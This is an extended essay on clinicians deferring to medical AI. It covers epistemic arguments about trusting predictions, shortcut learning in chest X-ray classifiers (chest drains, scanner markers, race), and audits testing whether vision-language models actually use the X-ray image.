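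A clinician in the 50% row isn't justified in believing that the scan is abnormal, but she still has ample reason to order another test. Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Read literally, the claim that it is necessary is too strong. Most of the ECG software's flags were false alarms, yet a cardiologist should still order the ultrasound. To justify ordering it, she needs a justified belief about how likely an abnormality is.

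### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Reliabilists judge a model by whether it keeps getting answers right, but that can depend on how it gets them. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that treatment, and the prediction would no longer have been accurate.

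A reliabilist can reply that the hospital would be relying on the wrong track record. The network was reliable about who dies under usual care, but nobody had tested it on who can safely do without that care. This is a fair reply, but it requires somebody to understand what the model's success depends on, at least well enough to see when a new use would make the model unreliable. External validation won't always reveal the problem, since some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Lithium is safer in this respect because patients' bodies, though they vary, don't vary with the make of the scanner or the local rules for admission.

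The philosopher Humphreys has a different objection, that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability no matter how rare they are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends the frequency-based view against him. Two programs for dosing chemotherapy could each be right 99 times in 100, with one program's wrong dose 5% too high and the other's ten times too high. Counting right answers would rate the programs equally, which no hospital should do. But a hospital can account for the difference by weighing each error by its harm, as the treatment threshold does, and still use track records.

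### Overruling what nobody can check

Many ethical guidelines, and some laws on human oversight, leave the final decision to the clinician. The reasoning is roughly that she is responsible for what happens to the patient and can't take responsibility for a claim she can't assess, so she may set the model's report aside. On this view, the physician with the CT scan can go by her own reading.

A general policy of accepting only the predictions clinicians can confirm discards the model's output where it adds most. No cardiologist could have confirmed any of the ECG software's 3,036 flags from the tracing, and overriding them all would have meant dismissing 926 correct warnings. Under such a policy, clinicians can use a model to catch their oversights but not to learn anything they were unable to see. Pozzi and colleagues cite a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where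 staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously hurt, but they acknowledge a lack of documented cases like this with medical AI.

Defenders of overruling can argue that clinicians should be permitted, not required, to overrule the AI, because they sometimes have information the model lacks. That is sensible, but clinicians would still need to know when to use the permission. Pozzi and colleagues complain that a guideline to overrule AI "when necessary" leaves people to work out when that is. Being unable to verify a prediction is a poor criterion, because it also applies to unverifiable predictions that are correct.

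Overruling an AI tool also has drawbacks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy, and if the tool was right, it delays treatment of the patient's cancer. Clinicians may well find it easier to defer to the tool, even when they are formally free to overrule it.

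Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with it. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that this position undervalues the trained instinct of experienced doctors. The first objection is weaker now that AI has scored higher in all eight comparisons reviewed in *Nature Medicine*, although mostly on invented or tidied-up cases. The second is partly testable, because any diseases that a doctor's instinct catches and the model misses should appear among the cases where only the clinician was right.

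### The model as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel would let a physician use the model but not let it settle the diagnosis. They argue that when two physicians disagree, the one in charge of the patient has to justify her final decision, and the two can work towards a justification by exchanging reasons. A model gives no reasons of the required kind, doesn't respond to hers, and can't bear responsibility. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which she may proceed if the model's diagnosis matches hers but must ask another physician if it contradicts hers.

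Kempt and Nagel support their view with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her, then dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. They may be right, but his death doesn't make his diagnosis any less likely to be correct. If he had suspected cancer, she would have good reason to order a biopsy.

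With the CT scan, the rule sends the images to another radiologist, which could work well if the abnormality is visible and the first reader missed it. It works badly for a sign that no human can see, because other cardiologists would also find nothing on the ECG and side with the first. For predictions like these, the tie-breaker has to be a different kind of evidence, such as an ultrasound.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule, which accepts an answer when the clinician and the AI agree. Two parties can agree by coincidence or for different reasons, and both can be wrong, so they think agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician would then need a colleague's opinion in every case, and the AI would save no time. They are right that agreement proves less than it seems to, but agreements don't warrant as much checking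 as disagreements. In the first example, 94.9% of the answers on which the clinician and model agreed were right, and correcting a shared error took about five times as many tests as correcting an error among the disagreements. A hospital short of radiologists has good reason to review the disagreements first and only a sample of the agreements.

Kempt and Nagel acknowledge drawbacks to the rule. It gives up part of the speed that makes AI attractive, and it works only where there are physicians to ask. Where there are none, Kempt and Nagel would let the need for care outweigh their concerns. A physician might also look at the model's answer first and fit her own diagnosis to it, so in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) they suggest software that responds only after she has committed to a diagnosis.

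### Deferring on facts and on treatment

Holm argues that an AI output can't by itself settle what to do, however accurate it is. A medical decision answers a practical question, such as which treatment is best for a particular patient. Any argument for an answer needs premises about what matters to that patient, who might refuse a treatment that would stop her doing something she loves. The AI output supplies only statistical information.

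This seems correct, but it is equally true of a biopsy result, which doesn't choose a treatment either, so it gives no reason to distrust the model about the fact. Holm also argues that when doctor and patient decide together, the doctor will need an explanation of the output. In his example, from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and her doctor can't tell her why it ranks this above the alternatives. She is surely owed more than an assurance that the software is very accurate, but she mainly needs to know the likely result of each option, including survival, side effects and how uncertain the figures are. She also needs to know what the system ranked the options by, since a ranking by length of life may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. The developers can tell her doctor what the ranking was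 based on without anyone tracing the calculations. Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some decisions that don't involve this kind of shared choice.

Pozzi and colleagues describe a case in which the facts aren't in dispute. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, prefers close monitoring without treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full-dose treatment would prevent three serious clots and cause two major bleeds in every 100 such patients. Even if both accept the model's figures, someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the treatment, while someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad should decline it, because two bleeds would then outweigh three clots. The doctor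 might also settle on a short course of treatment, which neither she nor the system initially proposed.

Even doctors who share a principle can act differently. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. For the sake of safety, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

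A clinician can therefore defer to a model on the chance of each outcome and let the patient or parents weigh those outcomes. But when software reports only "abnormal" or "normal", its developers have already chosen a cut-off, and with it a balance between missed disease and false alarms. A clinician who acts on the label alone accepts that balance without knowing what it is. A calibrated probability would leave the choice to the clinician and patient.

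### Who answers for the treatment

Parsons and Rodman, two American physicians, argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must take responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that they accept AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and real patients often differ from those in trials. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", they write, and someone must answer for the deviation. They think a clinician can do this only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome, which AI lacks because it is "a system with nothing to lose".

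The August 2026 essay in JAMA takes nearly the opposite view. According to Advisory Board (2026), it argues that generative AI rivals or outperforms physicians at tasks including managing chronic diseases and prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. Parsons and Rodman can reply to the claim about prescribing that the guidelines often don't fit the patient, as they believe. But that doesn't settle whether physicians' departures from guidelines help more patients than they hurt. Having a stake in the outcome might make a doctor more careful, but it might also make her more cautious than her patient would like. Only patients' outcomes could show which effect is larger.

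Their argument is stronger as an account of responsibility than as a case for relying on one's own judgement. A surgeon answers for an operation even when she planned it around a pathologist's report that she couldn't have written or checked. Similarly, the physician with the CT scan can take responsibility for ordering a further test when the AI flags an abnormality she can't see. She would have to know how often such flags prove correct in patients like hers, and discuss with the patient whether the test is worth having. The American College of Physicians asks for something close to this in its 2026 ethics guidance. According to epocrates, the College expects doctors to be able to explain an AI system's function and its relevance to the individual patient, much as they already do with trial findings.

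## Shortcut failures in image classifiers

A model may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Its overall accuracy can then be a poor guide to how reliable its prediction is for an individual patient. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, and the best-known example is the detection of collapsed lungs.

### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and then take more X-rays to check on the lung. A hospital's archive therefore contains many images labelled "pneumothorax" in which the drain is already in place. A neural network trained on such an archive can learn the wrong thing as follows:

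1. Software takes the labels from radiologists' written reports. A treated patient's report still mentions the pneumothorax, so her image gets the same label as an untreated patient's.
2. The network estimates a probability for each training image, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Any feature that tends to occur with the label will help.
3. A drain is a bright, distinct line. The edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint, and developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which loses fine detail. The drain is therefore easier to learn.
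4. Once the network detects drains, it gets most of the pneumothorax images right, so few errors remain to push it towards learning the lung's edge.
5. The developers test it on other images from the same archive. Most of the pneumothoraces there have drains too, so the network scores well.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern in a network trained on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. The network's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a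 drain and 60% of the time when there wasn't.

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had already been treated with a chest drain. A program that detected only drains would have found all of these and missed every untreated case. The untreated cases are the most important to find, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

A shortcut like this also makes a model less useful than its accuracy suggests. A clinician who sees a drain already knows why it is there, so most of the model's correct answers would fall in the "both right" row of the disagreement table. The model is least accurate for the patients she might need help with. The problem isn't confined to the NIH dataset. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two datasets that a model gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, in both sexes and whether or not the patient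 had a pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups that an overall score conceals, and shortcuts are only one cause of it. A network for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Of the 643 fractures, 38 were subtle, so they hardly affected the overall rate. A radiologist is more likely to want a second opinion on a subtle fracture than on an obvious one, so the 90.0% is more relevant.

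### Hospitals, scanners and markers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a network can also exploit which hospital an image came from, which has less to do with the disease than a drain does. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

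A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so the network achieved much of its combined score by telling the two sites apart. Over 90% of the two sites' pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

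Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left or right helped greatly, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

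To test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets with the same overall rate (5%) but different rates at the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

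A developer who had only the middle column would pick the network in the first row, which did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images were labelled as pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without a shortcut. In two of the five comparisons between hospitals that Zech and colleagues made with the original data, though, the network did about as well at the new hospital as at its own.

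The datasets used to train early Covid-19 detectors were even worse. In 2020 several groups took Covid X-rays from one source and Covid-free X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 Covid images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and Covid-free images from NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid on it.

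DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Heat maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. Because a heat map only suggests a cause, they tested the markers by swapping them between one X-ray with Covid and one without. The network's predicted odds of Covid rose about a million-fold for the Covid-free image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the Covid image. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of equally large patches had as big an effect. The exact factors mean little because they come from a single pair of images, but the swap would hardly have changed the predictions of a network that used only the lungs.

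DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be required before clinical use, whereas Durán and Jongsma doubt that such methods can replace tests of reliability. The marker swap suggests a way to reconcile these views, because the heat map helped identify which test to run and the edited images provided the evidence.

### Shortcuts that pass external validation

DeGrave and colleagues found that a model's good performance at new hospitals doesn't prove it is detecting disease. External validation exposes a shortcut only if the feature the model relies on is no longer linked to the disease at the new hospital. The style of a left-right marker loses that link because it varies between hospitals, but other features can stay linked to the disease almost anywhere.

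DeGrave and colleagues give three examples of shortcuts that could work at more than one hospital. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and they can tell whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Both abilities carried over to new hospitals. If men are more likely to have Covid at both hospitals, or if staff at both X-ray sicker patients from the front, a network can use these features and still perform well at the second. The third example is patient positioning, which differed between Covid and Covid-free images in a similar way in both datasets. Since half of the networks' performance had already disappeared, and shared shortcuts could explain part of the rest, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of Covid. They inferred this without measuring how much each shared shortcut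 contributed.

Hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a classifier can use the drain as a shortcut across hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that a network trained to detect pneumothorax might detect the drain instead and wrongly clear emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet and so have no drain. They wrote that such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

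Shortcuts matter even when the model has been accurate so far, for two reasons. First, a new use can break the link between the shortcut and the disease, as in the asthma case. A model that relies on chest drains, for example, may fail on newly arrived patients, who don't have drains yet. Second, the clinician may count the same evidence twice. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. A doctor on the ward already knows that her patients are at higher risk. If the model's score is high partly because it detects the ward's scanner, and she raises her own estimate in response, she counts that higher risk twice.

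The same could be true of the ECG software that detects weak hearts, since its flags could partly reflect the patient's age, which the cardiologist already knows. To find out what a model adds, a hospital has to test it on patients who are alike in whatever the clinician can already see. For pneumothorax, that means testing it on X-rays taken before anyone inserts a drain.

### Signals that people cannot see

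Radiologists can see drains and markers once they know to look for them, but networks can also use cues that people don't notice. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, showed this by training networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. An AUC measures how well a network ranks patients, not the share it classifies correctly.

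The networks had found real patterns, but beer and beans did not cause them. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, that a network could tell which clinical centre an X-ray from the same project came from with over 95% accuracy. Patients differed between the centres, so if people at one centre drank less beer, a network could predict beer drinking better than chance by recognising the centre. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, removing such cues helped only a little because the networks then learned others. A network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

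Shortcuts make it harder to justify deferring to predictions that clinicians cannot verify. A cardiologist who sees nothing in an ECG that a model has flagged is in much the same position as a surgeon who cannot tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient eats beans, and both models beat chance on new patients. The ECG model has more in its favour, since a weak heart could plausibly alter the heart's electrical activity and the model also worked at other health systems. Beating chance on held-out images from the same source is weak evidence that a model has found a sign of disease.

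Race is a more serious case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Radiologists generally believe they can't do this themselves. The team tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. With only a ninth of the image, the networks usually did nearly as well as with all of it, and they still beat chance on images of four by four pixels.

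Gichoya and colleagues never identified the cue. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well from the videos, but they predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well between institutions. The evidence suggested that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The X-ray result may have a similar explanation that nobody has found, but a hospital trying to prevent its models from using race still wouldn't know what to remove.

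These findings don't prove that a diagnostic model uses race. The Dartmouth team say of their own results that a network that can learn a feature doesn't necessarily use it when trained for another task. Still, Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some reason for concern, in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. A clinician couldn't tell from one X-ray and one prediction whether this had happened to her patient.

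### Detecting shortcuts in newer models

The networks in these studies are old and fairly small, but newer and larger ones have similar problems. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a disease and leaves the rest of the image mostly unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When the researchers added one finding at a time to normal X-rays, all four existing models they tested also changed their predictions for findings that had not been added. In one large model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the patient's percentile by 20 to 58 points for every other finding tested.

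Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. That is probably part of the explanation, but the editing tool sometimes made unintended changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images in which the tool was supposed to add something unrelated, so some of the models' extra predictions may have been correct.

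*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained on X-rays and the text of medical reports. The researchers attached 17 probes, small classifiers that predict the disease from the model's internal values at successive stages of processing. Images with and without drains began to differ in the later stages, which fits earlier experiments with shortcuts that occupy one spot in an image. The final probe was overconfident, but its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the one from 2019.

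It is too early to call this progress, because the model and the test images were different and software had supplied some of the drain labels. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, three of those labelled "no drain" had one. They also found an image of a skull in a dataset of chest X-rays. An audit for shortcuts needs accurate labels for both the shortcut and the disease, which public datasets often lack.

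*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect shortcuts based on cues that people can't see. It compares the audited model with two others, one trained on balanced data, in which disease is equally common in both sexes, and one trained to predict sex. The method ranks the regions of the image by how much they influence each model. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex model's more than expected from the balanced model's ranking, the audited model is probably using sex as a shortcut. Auditors don't have to recognise the cue, but they do have to suspect that the model uses sex and have each patient's sex on record.

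### Correcting them

The simplest correction is to change the training images. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers left out every image with a drain and had people draw boxes around the pneumothorax. Both had AUCs above 0.94. This is a good result for patients without drains, who matter most, but it doesn't show how the systems would perform on an intensive-care patient who has a drain for a reason other than pneumothorax.

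Developers can't leave one sex out of the training data to stop a network from using sex as a shortcut, so they need another method. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using images chosen so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 on the normal test set, which would not have raised concern. On a test set with the pattern reversed, where most of the patients with fluid were women, its AUC fell to 0.46, worse than chance.

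Müller and Berens compared several remedies. Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. Disentanglement splits the network's internal representation into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for sex, z₂, and trains it to minimise

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how heavily to penalise that. Rebalancing alone raised the AUC on the reversed test set from 0.46 to 0.84. The best disentanglement methods reached 0.85, so the extra machinery hardly improved the diagnosis. It did remove more information about sex. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still tell the patient's sex from the disease part 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 54% for the best disentanglement methods, where 50% is a guess. Both remedies need a developer who already knows about the shortcut and has labels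 for it.

Cooke and colleagues also used their edited X-rays for training. Adding them to the real images raised a model's AUC by 3% to 19% on datasets that the editing tool or the model had been trained on, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings on other datasets. But because each edit added only one disease, the new model learned a milder fault, underestimating a second disease when it had detected a first. This matters in hospitals, where patients often have several diseases.

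*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, describes an approach that works without labels for the shortcut. The team trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays. Half had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half had neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. Across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, the classifier's lowest accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0% on this measure.

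To correct the shortcut, an AI agent examined the 120 internal features of the image model that best separated the two classes and scored each on whether it seemed to be evidence of pneumothorax or irrelevant. Without being told which images had drains, it flagged drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders as irrelevant. Fel and colleagues then trained the classifier with a penalty on how much its output changed when the irrelevant features changed. The classifier could still detect a drain, but the penalty discouraged it from basing its answer on one. In several versions, this method matched or beat training on balanced data.

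An agent that can find a shortcut nobody listed would remove a real obstacle, but a corrected model may still be too inaccurate to defer to. Even the balanced classifier was right for only 56.0% of its worst group, little better than chance, and that group had just 25 test patients. A penalty can stop a classifier from relying on drains without making it able to detect a collapsed lung.

### At the bedside and in an audit

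A clinician can watch for visible cues that the model may be using as shortcuts. If the model reports a pneumothorax in a patient who already has a chest drain, the result may add nothing to what she knows. She should give little weight to a negative result in a breathless patient without a drain unless someone has tested the model on untreated patients. She may also notice that the image came from a new or portable scanner, or that the patient was lying in an unusual position. Sometimes she can compare two X-rays of the same patient. If the model's score has risen after a drain went in and the lung re-expanded, the score is wrong, probably because the model is detecting the drain.

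A clinician can't see a pattern in the model's misses, because she learns about few of them and doesn't know which ones have something in common. She also can't tell whether a score reflects the patient's race, the department or the year of the X-ray. Detecting either problem requires sorting many predictions with known outcomes into groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to sort images into subgroups. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but this misses any they didn't think of. A radiologist can read through the errors, which is how one noticed the chest drains, but another might have overlooked them. Software can also group images that the network processes similarly and compare the groups' error rates. With the pneumothorax images, this produced a high-error group in which 17% had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. With X-rays of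 bones and joints, it separated the known subgroups poorly.

Some failures may escape all of these methods. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall because of properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains, so sorting patients by age, sex or any other recorded category won't reveal them. Grouping images by the network's internal values may not help either, since training tends to make networks insensitive to such variation. A hospital could still detect the drop by measuring accuracy again after each change of scanner or image-processing software, even if it couldn't identify the image property responsible.

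## Audits of whether vision-language models use the image

The classifiers that detected chest drains or scanner markers took their answers from the image. But a vision-language model, which receives an image with a written question and replies in words, can sometimes answer without using the image. Suppose a test asks whether an X-ray shows cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and most of the X-rays paired with this question do. A model that always replies "yes" will score well. A less crude model could learn from medical text which findings are common, and say "yes" to those and "no" to the rest.

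This matters for deference because the clinician usually writes the question. If she asks about an enlarged heart, she probably already suspects one. A "yes" that depends only on her wording reflects that suspicion, and if she treats it as a second opinion, she becomes more confident without any new evidence.

### Swapping the X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models use the image by keeping the question fixed and changing the X-ray. They audited eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, was an image classifier that received only the X-ray.

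The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of them, the finding was present and a radiologist had drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 asked about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a deliberate error, described the X-ray.

For the questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues took each answer that a system got right and asked again with two other patients' X-rays. One had the same label for the finding and the other had the opposite label. This gives three measures, all in percent:

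- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of correct answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, had a UAR of 74.3, meaning it changed 25.7% of its correct answers when the image changed but the label stayed the same. It changed 48.4% when the label was reversed, so its SSP is 48.4 − 25.7, or 22.7. The subtraction matters because some models change their answers when the image changes, even if the label does not. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so its answers hardly depended on the disease.

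| System | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
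| RAD-DINO (no question) | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the questions about findings. Gemma's SSP differs slightly from what the formula gives because each column leaves out a few unanswered questions.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, received every X-ray and answered "yes" to every question. An SSP of zero means that a "yes" is as likely for a patient without the disease as for one with it, so it shouldn't change a clinician's estimate of whether the patient has the disease. Accuracy doesn't reveal this. MedGemma-1.5-4B was almost seven points less accurate than Qwen, yet its answers depended more on the image.

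MedGemma-27B-text was given no X-rays, yet it scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two of the vision-language models. Answering "no" every time would have scored almost as high, at 52.0%. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% by answering "yes" to nearly everything, which put it ahead of Gemma, the best vision-language model overall. On the 1,400 mixed questions, it scored only 46.4%.

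Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that the four systems that do use the image keep about half of their correct answers when the label is reversed. A system that used every X-ray but read it badly would produce much the same result, so this doesn't show that the systems ignored the X-ray half the time. Qwen gave the right answer for 61% of the replacement X-rays, calculated as the average of its UAR and OFR. On the original X-rays, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 62%. The swaps therefore add little to a test that has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and counts errors on both, but they add a lot when the test set has many more of one group than the other, as many do.

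How much a model uses the image also depends on the finding. The four models that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) when the label was reversed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed under 6%. A clinician could have some reason to consider such a model's answers about pneumonia, but almost none to consider those about atelectasis.

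A high SSP doesn't prove that a model detects the disease, because the two patients' X-rays differ in more than the label. Swapping the X-ray of a patient with a treated pneumothorax for a healthy patient's removes the chest drain along with the pneumothorax, so a model that detects only drains will still change its answer correctly.

### Hiding the evidence

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which part of the image mattered by blacking out the area inside the radiologist's box and measuring the share of correct answers that changed. The share was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma, 17.5% for Qwen and 6.3% for RAD-DINO. Blacking out an equally large area elsewhere changed fewer answers, which indicates that the image content inside the box affected the answers.

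A model that keeps its answer after a black box is added may still be using the image, because the rest of an X-ray often contains enough evidence, especially when the disease affects both lungs or the box is in the wrong place. RAD-DINO, whose answers followed the label most closely in the swaps, was affected least by the black boxes. Two radiologists who read the same altered images changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers. When two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, they judged only 58 and 47 to be accurate.

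Results from removing the X-ray altogether are even harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced it with visual noise or a photograph of a cat, the vision-language models that normally use the image either declined to answer or said "no". They kept their correct "no" answers and lost their other correct answers, so their scores depended mainly on how many of the right answers were "no".

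The models were slightly less confident in correct answers when they had relied on the image, so a clinician could not take high confidence as a sign that they had used it. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the box was hidden and 93.5% for correct answers that didn't. Gemma's averages were 97.9% and 99.7%. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0% across the systems, so high confidence did not mean that an answer was right either.

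Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. The systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. Those that used the image found most of the disease but also reported it in 40% to 49% of the patients who didn't have it. The radiologists had an advantage because they viewed the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224. Still, on these figures a radiologist would have no reason to defer to any of the eight systems.

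Such a comparison can easily mislead. In a second set of 80 cases, all of which had the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

### Stronger models

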